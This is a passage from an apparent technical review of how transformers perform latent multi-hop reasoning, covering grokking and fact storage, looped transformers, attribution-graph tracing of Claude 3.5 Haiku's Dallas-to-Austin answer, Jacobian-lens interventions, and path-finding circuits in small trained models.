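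To find out what had changed, they used the logit lens and a form of activation patching. After grokking, the model had a clear two-stage circuit (a set of connected activations that carry out the task). The layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and write the bridge entity at the position of the first relation, while keeping the second relation available at its own position. The layers above use the bridge entity and the second relation to look up the answer.

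The logit lens could already decode the bridge entity at layer 5 before grokking, when changing that activation had little effect on the answer. This makes sense because a two-hop prompt begins with the same two symbols as a one-hop prompt, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the activations at the first relation are identical in both. The model must be able to output the bridge entity there in case the prompt ends. Someone who relied on the logit lens alone could have concluded that the model was doing half of a two-hop computation while it was still mostly answering from memory.

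Wang and colleagues explain the eventual switch by the number of facts the model has to store. Their main experiment had 7.2 two-hop training facts for each single fact they were built from, or 273,600 in total. To memorize everything, the model must store these as well as the 40,000 single facts. The two-stage circuit needs only the single facts in the lower layers and a second copy of some of them in the upper layers, at most 80,000 in all. Training with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, favors the solution that stores fewer facts. As this explanation predicts, the model generalized sooner when the data contained more two-hop facts per single fact. With 18 two-hop facts per single fact, it reached 97% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

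The model fails on reserved facts for the same reason. The upper layers store a copy of a fact only if the training data uses it as a second hop. The training data never uses the reserved facts this way, so the model stores them only in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the bridge entity is available.

A second task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age. This also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once and the upper layers can compare the results. After grokking, this model did generalize to reserved facts. So models can reason with facts they have only seen on their own, provided one lookup doesn't need the result of another.

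In Wang and colleagues' study, the failed questions used reserved facts in both hops, so the results don't show which hop caused the failure. Results from Zhang and colleagues' 8-layer model, described in the previous section, suggest it was the second hop. That model's accuracy stayed near chance whenever the second hop used a reserved fact. When only the first hop used one, accuracy eventually rose, though later than on other new questions.

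The first hop has an advantage in this setup because training on single facts already teaches the model to produce the bridge entity at the right position. The delay seems to come from how the model represents that entity. Early in training, when Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge entity's activation with one for the same entity from a reserved fact, the model usually stopped answering correctly. The swap began to work at about the time the model began to answer questions with a reserved first hop. Apparently the upper layers could use the bridge entity only once its representation no longer depended on which fact had produced it. Replacing the activation with noise lowered accuracy, so the model did depend on it.

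Zhang and colleagues tested how much computation the upper layers do for the second hop. On one-hop questions, multiplying the layer 5 activation by a single matrix could predict the final activation almost perfectly. On two-hop questions, the fit was much worse. This supports their explanation that the upper layers learn only to translate single facts into outputs.

These results would explain most of what Balesni and colleagues found. In their first experiment, the second fact in each test question had never served as a second hop, whereas a natural fact such as who created Scala may well have served as one in the model's original training data. Their training examples also did little to favor storing a second copy of any fact. Each bridge entity appeared in only one two-hop fact, so memorizing 450 two-hop answers took no more storage than making second copies of 450 birthplaces. This explanation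 is still a guess for large language models, because none of these studies located both copies of a fact in such a model.

### Storing a fact twice

If a model needs two copies of each fact, it should also need about twice the storage. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this by measuring how much small transformers could learn. Earlier work had found that a well-trained transformer can memorize about 2 bits of information per parameter. Suppose there are N people, each with R relations (mother, boss and so on) to other people. Naming one person out of N takes log₂N bits, so there are three possible costs:

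memorizing every two-hop answer: N · R² · log₂N

storing each fact twice: 2 · N · R · log₂N

storing each fact once and using it for both hops: N · R · log₂N

With 10,000 people and 17 relations, these come to about 38 million, 4.5 million and 2.3 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need roughly 19 million, 2.3 million or 1.1 million parameters. (This leaves out the cost of learning the people's names, which Johnston and colleagues included.)

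The models had 250,000 to 15 million parameters and were trained on up to 250,000 invented people. Their capacity fit the second formula best when they answered directly, but came closer to the third when they wrote out the bridge entity first. This is expected, because writing out the name lets the model use the same copy of the facts again. The evidence is only moderate, because the study's own one-hop models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter rather than 2, the curves didn't follow the formula exactly, and results for deeper models were less consistent.

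Tests on new questions supported the same conclusion. Johnston and colleagues kept every fact in the training data as a one-hop question, but removed some facts from the first or second position in two-hop questions. The models then failed on two-hop questions that used a fact in the position it had been removed from. They could answer new two-hop questions only if training had included the first fact as a first hop and the second as a second hop.

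This result is stricter than that of Zhang and colleagues, whose model eventually managed with a new first hop. The question format may explain the difference. Johnston and colleagues used English questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?". In the one-hop version, the model answers only after the question mark, so it doesn't need to have the mother's name ready at the word "mother". Training on single facts would then give less practice at the first hop than it does when the prompts are bare symbols.

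That might also help explain an odd result from Johnston and colleagues. They trained linear probes to find the bridge entity, and the probes did no better on models that combined facts than on models that had memorized the answers, even though the two kinds of model differed clearly in how much they could store and which questions they could answer.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same dependence on training data when facts were written as ordinary English biographies. They trained models of up to 774 million parameters on 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered 93% to 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born.

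Karmim and colleagues then added two-hop facts about one group of people to the original training data, in nine different mixtures of formats. They fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three quarters of that group and tested them on the rest. The best mixture brought accuracy to 76%, but no mixture raised accuracy above 2% for people outside the group. Some of the 76% may reflect memorization, because the added texts stated two-hop facts about the group members in the test. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

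Adding English texts that left out the bridge entity raised accuracy on the group to 54%, but accuracy stayed at 2% when the added texts named the entity. So texts that spelled out the reasoning didn't by themselves teach the models to do it internally.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer does not need second copies of facts. Within one forward pass, it runs the same block of layers several times, feeding each run's output into the next. In the earlier example, where layer 5 finds Lennon but layer 3 stores the fact about his spouse, a looped model would reach layer 3 again with Lennon in the residual stream. Back-patching does much the same manually for a single activation.

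When Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers of their model share weights with the lower four, the model began to generalize to reserved facts, though much more slowly than to other new questions. Zhang and colleagues tested the same design on invented facts and on real ones from Wikidata. The table gives accuracy on new two-hop questions.

| Reserved facts in the question | Ordinary model, invented facts | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, real facts |
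|---|---|---|---|
| None | Near 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First hop | Rises late in training | 97% | 98% |
| Second hop | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Both hops | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

Looping also seems to remove the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspected. Zhang and colleagues compared the vector for the bridge entity at layer 5 with the vector at layer 1 when the entity's name is in the prompt. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped model. Because the same weights process both vectors in the looped model, training pushes them towards a common form.

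Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found that looped models could answer questions with more hops than any they had seen in training if they ran for more loops. Past a certain point, extra loops made the predictions worse, which limits how many hops can be added this way.

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, studied what happens from one loop to the next. Looping doesn't let a model store more, since earlier work had found that looped and ordinary models of the same size memorize about equally much. It does change when stored facts become available. Massoli and colleagues trained models on invented biographies and used a version of the tuned lens to measure how much of an answer they could read after each loop:

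readable bits = H₀ − cross-entropy

Here H₀ is the information needed to pick the answer from all possible ones. For 200 cities it is log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. The cross-entropy is how much uncertainty about the answer remains after decoding the activations.

Models with four loops took longer to make facts readable when they had more facts to store. Readable information reached 95% of its final value after about 2 loops when the model had memorized facts about 20,000 people, and after 3.8 loops with 100,000. This delay was avoidable. When Massoli and colleagues trained models to give the answer after every loop, with a separate output adjustment for each, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop.

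One experiment on chains of facts used a model from Kohli and colleagues that runs a block of four layers six times. The prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to recall every fact from its weights. Probes detected the bridge entities in chain order over successive loops.

Massoli and colleagues then intervened on chains of ten hops. At one position, they replaced the part of the activation that encoded the current bridge entity with the corresponding part from a chain that had a different starting entity but the same remaining relations. In 79% to 97% of cases, doing this in loops 2 to 5 changed the final answer to the one that followed from the new bridge entity. Changing random parts of the activation by the same amount had a far smaller effect.

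When Massoli and colleagues inserted the other chain's activation in loops 1 to 4, the next two entities in the chain usually changed within one loop, but the new answer almost never appeared before the fifth loop. So the model was continuing the chain from the new bridge entity, not copying a final answer already contained in the activation. In another control, they inserted an activation from a chain that had reached the same entity by a different relation, and the model still gave the original answer in over 99.5% of cases. This is good causal evidence that the looped model recalls one fact after another, but it comes from a single small model trained on symbols, and language models trained on ordinary text may behave differently.

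## Tracing a two-hop answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of a two-hop answer in a commercial language model. The model is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The bridge entity between Dallas and Austin is Texas.

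Most methods in the previous sections read or change activations at chosen layers, leaving the researcher to work out how a result in one layer leads to a result in another. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a tool that traces those connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool works.

### Replacing the MLPs with readable features

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the tool replaces the MLPs with a transcoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the same input, using features like those of a sparse autoencoder.

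In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. (A crosscoder also covers several layers, but it reconstructs their activations and doesn't stand in for the MLPs.) In symbols:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D(1→ℓ) a₁ + D(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) aₗ

xₗ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and the matrix Eₗ turns it into one number per feature. JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero, which leaves the feature activations aₗ. The matrix D(k→ℓ) maps the feature activations of layer k to their contributions to the MLP output at layer ℓ, and the sum of these contributions, ŷₗ, estimates the real output yₗ. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷₗ and yₗ, plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features low.

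The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Each feature can write to later layers, which makes the resulting diagrams much simpler because one feature can replace a series of similar features in successive layers.

### From the replacement model to an attribution graph

Putting the transcoder's estimates in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer. In an 18-layer test model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. (Ameisen and colleagues left out easy cases, where the original was more than 80% confident.)

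That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between the MLP's true output and the estimate at every layer and position, and add these differences back as error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights each head assigns to each position) and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run.

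The local model now reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. The match would be exact even if the features were useless. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

With attention and rescaling frozen, the effect of one feature on another is linear. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

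A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every direct route from s to t, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. If a Dallas feature has activation 4 and its weight to a Texas feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input. Adding up all the incoming contributions gives the total input, which JumpReLU then compares with the threshold.

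An attribution graph is a diagram of these connections for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the most likely outputs. A full graph can have millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand.

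Every graph lacks two kinds of information. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the answer ends when it reaches one. And because attention is frozen, the graph shows that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt but not why a head attended to "Dallas". This second gap can matter a lot, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small". The features for "antonym" seem to act largely by changing where heads attend, which the method can't detect.

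### The two routes from Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activate a group of features that respond to various Texas-related contexts. In parallel, features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and these "say a capital" features then raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through features that promote that particular word.

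An edge also runs directly from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model both reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut on the same question. If both routes can contribute to one answer, some of the questions excluded from SOCRATES because of possible shortcuts probably also involve two-step reasoning.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They set one group of features at a time to minus twice its normal activation. Without intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. According to the charts in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, inhibiting the Texas features cut this to 6% and left the "say a capital" features unchanged. Inhibiting the Dallas features switched off the Texas features too, and the model named capitals of other states,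 mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When the researchers inhibited the features for "capital" or "say a capital", the most likely output became "Texas", the result of the first hop.

Setting a feature to minus twice its normal value does more than remove it, so the fall from 98% to 6% doesn't measure how much the model normally depends on the Texas features.

The best evidence comes from swapping the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues made a graph for the same question about Oakland, found the features for California, and activated them in the Dallas prompt while inhibiting those for Texas. The model then answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with four other places.

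| Features inserted in place of Texas | Strength of insertion | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still contained "Dallas" each time, but the answer changed to match the inserted place. A memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that, so the later layers must be using something from the intermediate step. Features for places that aren't U.S. states had to be inserted much more strongly, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit for the original prompt.

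The swap does not rule out that the California features might themselves promote "Sacramento", in which case inserting them would also insert part of the answer. A later experiment, described below, tested for this.

It is also unclear how typical the example is. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from those successes. But the circuit doesn't seem unique to Claude. *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers have found very similar circuitry for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and another closed model, also by interpreting graphs manually.

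Using the same method, Lindsey and colleagues found planning that extends over several positions as well as layers. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at this point in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. This is good causal evidence of look-ahead, because the planned word influenced the words leading up to it. The model also had two candidate words, which is one ingredient of search, but the experiments don't show whether it compared them. The researchers found planned words in only about half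 of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

### Two steps drawn as one

A graph can also be wrong about the number of steps. When a cross-layer transcoder is trained, the sparsity penalty for one feature is

λ · tanh(c · ‖D‖ · a)

where a is the feature's activation, λ and c are constants, and D joins everything the feature writes, to all layers, into one long vector. ‖D‖ is the length of that vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, ‖D‖ is √4, or 2. Four separate features that each write to one layer have a combined length of 4. The tanh function also never exceeds 1, so a feature that already has a high penalty pays almost nothing to write to one more layer.

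This makes it easy for an early feature to reproduce what the model computes in a later layer. Suppose a model computes B from A in one layer, and C from B in a later layer. The transcoder can learn a single feature for A that writes B to the first layer's output and C to the second's. It then reproduces both outputs correctly, but the graph shows A leading directly to C, without B as an intermediate step.

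A small group of researchers showed that this can happen, using a network whose weights they had set by hand. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and its second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If a differs from b, then either e or f is 1. Likewise, if c differs from d, then either g or h is 1. So i is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The second layer needs the results of the first.

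The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It learned eight first-layer features that worked as a lookup table, and four of them recognized the four combinations with the answer 1. It reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. A graph based on this transcoder would show one step from the inputs to the answer. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the second one read only e, f, g and h, as the real second layer does.

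The evidence from language models is weaker, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers measured how much each layer's features contributed to the output on a few dozen prompts. Nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but it was spread fairly evenly across the layers with separate transcoders.

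The researchers also looked at how Gemma completes the MIT software license, where "sell" follows the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The separate transcoders had late-layer features for lists of present-tense verbs. Inhibiting these features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up. So the model seems to use general knowledge of grammar even when it recites a memorized text. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its graph looked like pure memorization. The researchers concede that the cross-layer version could be correct here, but the verb features' effect on the made-up license counts against that.

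One of several objections to their argument was that a one-layer network could compute the toy function equally well, so it may not matter that the transcoder found a one-layer solution. The researchers replied that a transcoder is supposed to reveal how the original network solved the task, and the original used two steps. Their reply seems right if the question is whether a model reasons in steps.

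Another critic cared about unfaithful graphs only if they led to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than +1 and −1. The researchers liked the idea but thought faithfulness required more than correct predictions, because two programs can multiply numbers by different methods and still agree on every input.

The researchers had proposed penalizing the vectors written to each layer separately and summing the penalties, which would remove the square-root discount. In a third reply, someone who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers. This is a single informal result, but it suggests that the discount isn't the whole explanation. The tanh cap may also contribute, since the proposed change wouldn't remove it.

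The transcoder's bias tends to hide intermediate steps. In the Dallas example, the Texas features appeared despite this bias, and swapping them changed the answer, which makes the two-step route more credible. The direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" is less certain, because the transcoder would produce such an edge if it had merged two steps into one, and none of the interventions tested the edge separately from the Texas route.

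### Features near the threshold

Researchers also use attribution graphs to predict what would happen if a feature were changed, and these predictions can fail for a different reason. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied graphs that connect sparse autoencoders in neighbouring layers of Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. Most of these autoencoders use a TopK rule, which keeps the k features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. In the 70-million-parameter model, they keep 16 of 32,768 features.

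A graph contains only the features that were active on the original prompt. If an intervention raises another feature's score from just below the cutoff to just above it, that feature's value jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff, and the graph doesn't show the jump. Such changes are common. When Li set one feature to zero, the selection in the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases.

Li measured the error of a prediction relative to the size of the true change, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1. For one pair of layers in the smaller model, the usual kind of graph had a median error of 0.74. Li's corrected version, which adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then selects again, had an error of 0.12. With autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score, the usual graph had an error of only 0.08, because a feature that crosses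 zero changes gradually.

Predictions along multi-step paths were less accurate. Li predicted the features two layers ahead by going through the features of the middle layer, as one does when following a path in a graph. The error was 0.88 for the usual graph and nearly 1 for the corrected one, compared with 0.05 when the prediction stayed in the residual stream until the last layer. The errors differ because the features don't capture everything in the middle layer, and the part they miss also changes after an intervention. Attribution graphs treat that part as fixed too, since their error nodes have no incoming edges.

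These results don't transfer directly to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its transcoder covers MLP outputs instead of the residual stream and gives each feature its own threshold, and Li tested neither. Predicting the features better also didn't help predict the model's output. On a test of subject-verb agreement, the corrected graph had nearly twice the error of the usual one (0.29 against 0.15) and was worse than assuming no change (0.24). So Li's results are a reason to trust the swaps in the Dallas experiment, which changed the real model's answer, more than the paths in the graph.

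### Swapping intermediate steps without a transcoder

A more recent study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), tested unstated intermediate steps without a transcoder, so the biases just described can't explain its results. Its title refers to a neuroscience theory in which the brain has a shared store of information that many processes can read. The researchers argue that language models have something similar, a small set of representations of words the model could say, which it also uses for reasoning.

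To find them, they built a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The averages form a matrix Jₗ, and the lens decodes the residual stream hₗ as

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ hₗ))

where W is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens is the same formula without Jₗ. Averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from what it happens to do in one prompt. The lens also assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream, which makes it possible to exchange one concept for another.

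In one prompt, the model has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They then tried this on 50 two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate entity with a random one from the same category. The answer for the new entity became the top prediction in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

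The problem from the Dallas swap remains, because the direction for "ant" might partly encode "6". To test this, the researchers swapped either the bridge entity or the answer at different depths. If the bridge swap worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, so the model apparently used the bridge entity before it had computed the answer. Together with the success rate on randomly chosen replacements, this result is stronger evidence for two-step reasoning in large models than the Dallas example alone.

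Another experiment shows that a small part of an activation can affect the answer more than the rest does. For each of 90 questions, the researchers built a direction for the bridge entity without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same entity in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all entities. They split this direction into a part that a few of the lens's word directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part made up 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also stopped it from affecting the word directions in later layers. A probe trained to detect the bridge entity could therefore rely mostly on information that has little effect on the answer.

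To remove these representations, the researchers deleted the ten strongest word directions at each position, over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to almost zero, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. Performance on math problems dropped considerably less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, as one would expect if written steps can replace internal ones.

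The clearest example of serial order is an arithmetic problem with two intermediate results. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. With layers numbered so that the last is 100, the lens's top word at the final position became 21 around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that each number affected the answer at these same depths, so the order of decoding matches the order of computation in this case.

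The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. In most of the models Biran and colleagues studied, the bridge entity first became decodable in those layers, on average, so the lens might miss the start of the first hop in such models.

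## Path-finding in small transformers

Researchers don't know the full algorithm behind any of the answers they have traced in large language models. They have come much closer with small transformers that find paths through graphs (sets of nodes joined by edges). Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) give the most complete account in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, for which they trained a model to find paths through trees.

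### The tree task

Each tree has 16 nodes, and each node has at most two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges in shuffled order as parent-child pairs, then names one leaf (a node without children) as the goal, and ends with the tree's root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node per token.

If the root has two children, their edges alone don't show which child leads to the goal. The model has to trace the connection through the rest of the tree in one forward pass, before it writes the first node. It has to do the same at the next fork.

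The model has six layers, each with one attention head, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 random trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It can't have memorized the answers, since by the researchers' count there are more than 10¹⁹ possible trees.

### Climbing from the goal

Every node except the root has exactly one parent, so climbing from the goal to the root involves no choices. The model works in this direction, which Brinkmann and colleagues call backward chaining.

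An example path has eight edges, with nodes numbered from 0 (the root) to 8 (the goal). As preparation, the attention head in layer 1 copies each edge's parent to the position of the child token that follows it, so that position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the last position of the prompt. Probes confirmed both operations. Their F1 score for reading an edge at the child's position rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00 (perfect) after it.

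The following layers contain attention heads that the researchers call deduction heads. Each attends to the edge whose child is the node reached so far and copies that edge's parent to the last position. (Induction heads copy in the opposite direction.) Layer 2 attends to the edge from 7 to 8 and adds node 7, layer 3 adds node 6, and so on. A model with L layers can climb L − 1 edges this way, so after layer 6 it has reached node 3, which is still three edges from the root.

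To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. The replacement comes from an input where, if the hypothesis is right, the activation represents the same thing. The output should then stay the same. Their hypothesis was that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. They took pairs of trees that shared this node but differed elsewhere, swapped the head's output between them, and calculated

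recovered performance = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Here L_scrubbed is the loss after the swap, L_model is the normal loss, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every output the same probability. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, swapping the heads in the first four layers still did little harm, but swapping those in the last two made the model give high probability to wrong outputs.

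A head whose output the model didn't use would also pass this test, so the result is convincing mainly together with the probes and the attention patterns, which show the heads moving up the path one edge at a time.

### Partial paths and a fallback

The last two layers behave differently on long paths because they combine pieces of path that the model has prepared elsewhere. The model stores these pieces at positions it doesn't otherwise need, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, such as commas or parents that layer 1 has already copied. Layer 1 copies a node into each register token, and the next layers climb from that node just as they climb from the goal.

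In the eight-edge example, the last position has reached node 5 by the end of layer 4. If by then one register token has climbed from node 5 to node 2 and another has climbed from node 2 to the root, layer 5 can add the first piece to the path at the last position, and layer 6 can add the second. The model then covers eight edges in six layers.

This depends on the register tokens starting from useful nodes. They come before the goal in the prompt, so the model can't choose their starting nodes based on the goal. The choice seems to follow fixed defaults. For example, one position usually starts from node 6, but uses another node if 6 is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet.

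A probe could read the partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. To test whether the model uses these paths, the researchers replaced the activations at the register tokens with activations from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five edges, and a substantial effect beyond that. The effect begins at the distance where backward chaining from the goal can no longer cover the whole path, which is good causal evidence that the model merges partial paths.

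When neither method finds the whole path, the model falls back on a heuristic that favors non-leaf children of the current node. The heads in layers 5 and 6 implement this by adjusting each node's score. Each edge lowers its child's score and raises its parent's, but the heads skip edges leading out of the current node. The scores of the current node's children are therefore not lowered, and they rise for children that have children of their own. For most other inner nodes, the increases and decreases roughly cancel, while the scores of other leaves fall. The model also lowers the scores of nodes already on the path.

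This guess is more accurate than it may seem, because long paths include most of the nodes. A path of 13 edges passes through 14 of the 16 nodes, so only two lie off it. When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing test without disturbing the inputs that the last two heads use for merging and for the heuristic, the model kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths. However, leaving more of the model undisturbed makes the test easier to pass.

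### How far the account extends

The account covers only part of what even this small model learned. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled edge lists but analyzed it only on lists that run from the leaves up to the root. In that order, the edges above a node come later in the prompt, so the node's position can't attend to them. If the list runs from the root down, every child's position can attend to the edges above it, and the model climbs the tree from all 15 child positions at once. *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers*, the team's summary, treats this as a sign of how hard it is to find one simple explanation that fits all inputs.

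The team also trained models with four heads per layer that could find paths in general directed graphs, but these had too many interacting components to interpret by hand. Other models of the original size seemed to use something like register tokens, though not in exactly the same way. One reader of the summary pointed out that the original model can use nearly all its layers for a single repeated step, whereas a model with many tasks would have to divide its layers among them. Language models therefore may not contain the same circuit.

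### Doubling the distance

A model can cover much longer distances if it merges partial paths everywhere, and from the start. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) describes such an algorithm in transformers trained on directed graphs without cycles, where a node can have several parents and several children. The prompt gives the edges, a start and a goal, and the model has to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal.

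In this algorithm, each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from that node or, if the model works backwards, a set of nodes that can reach it. Attention then copies the set stored at the position of a node on the edge of the current set, and the model combines the two sets. If both cover the same distance, the combined set covers twice that distance.

When the model works backwards through the eight-edge example, node 8 holds information about node 7 after layer 1. In layer 2, node 8 copies node 7's information about node 6, so it reaches back two edges. In layer 3, it copies from node 6, which by then holds information about nodes 5 and 4. In layer 4, it copies from node 4, which holds the rest of the path back to node 0. The table shows how many edges each method has covered after each layer, without register tokens.

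| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | | | | | |

Apart from the first layer, which assembles the edges, backward chaining needs eight layers and doubling needs three. Either may need another layer to bring the result to the output position. The first layer seems hard to avoid. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a one-layer transformer must grow in size with the square of the number of nodes just to look up a node's child in a dense graph. With two layers, the first of which only copies information from the preceding token, the required size per layer grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes.

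Saparov and colleagues found the doubling pattern in one trained model. On 100 graphs, each node on the path copied mainly from the node one step back in layers 1 and 2, two steps back in layer 3, and four steps back in layer 4. The pattern was less clear in a second model, where some layers seemed to work forwards and others backwards.

The researchers also looked for path merging across 2,000 graphs. For each graph, they changed individual attention weights to see which mattered, then changed parts of the prompt to see what information each important weight depended on. They counted a graph as explained if every node on the correct path reached the output through an unbroken series of merges. This held for almost all graphs in the trained models, but not in a model with random weights.

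The test shows that the merges are present and connected, but not that they alone produce the answer. Saparov and colleagues accept that the models may also use other methods. Many merges also combined smaller sets than they could have, so the models didn't always double the distance. Doubling it every time was largely unnecessary because the models had more layers than their training graphs required.

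In theory, a transformer's reach can triple with each layer, rather than just double. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer that receives each node's neighbours directly and has to decide which nodes are connected. They prove that L layers can handle distances of up to 3ᴸ, and no more if the weights are non-negative. Suppose each node has information about every node within distance d. A node can attend to another whose set overlaps with its own, which may be 2d away, and copy that node's set, which extends d further, for a total of 3d. Two layers can therefore cover a path of eight edges, since their limit is nine.

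The number of layers therefore doesn't fix the number of steps a model can take through a problem. This is consistent with the ordering rule, which limits how many operations can depend on one another. Doubling reduces the number of dependent operations by building pieces of path before it is clear whether they will be needed, which requires much more parallel work and storage.

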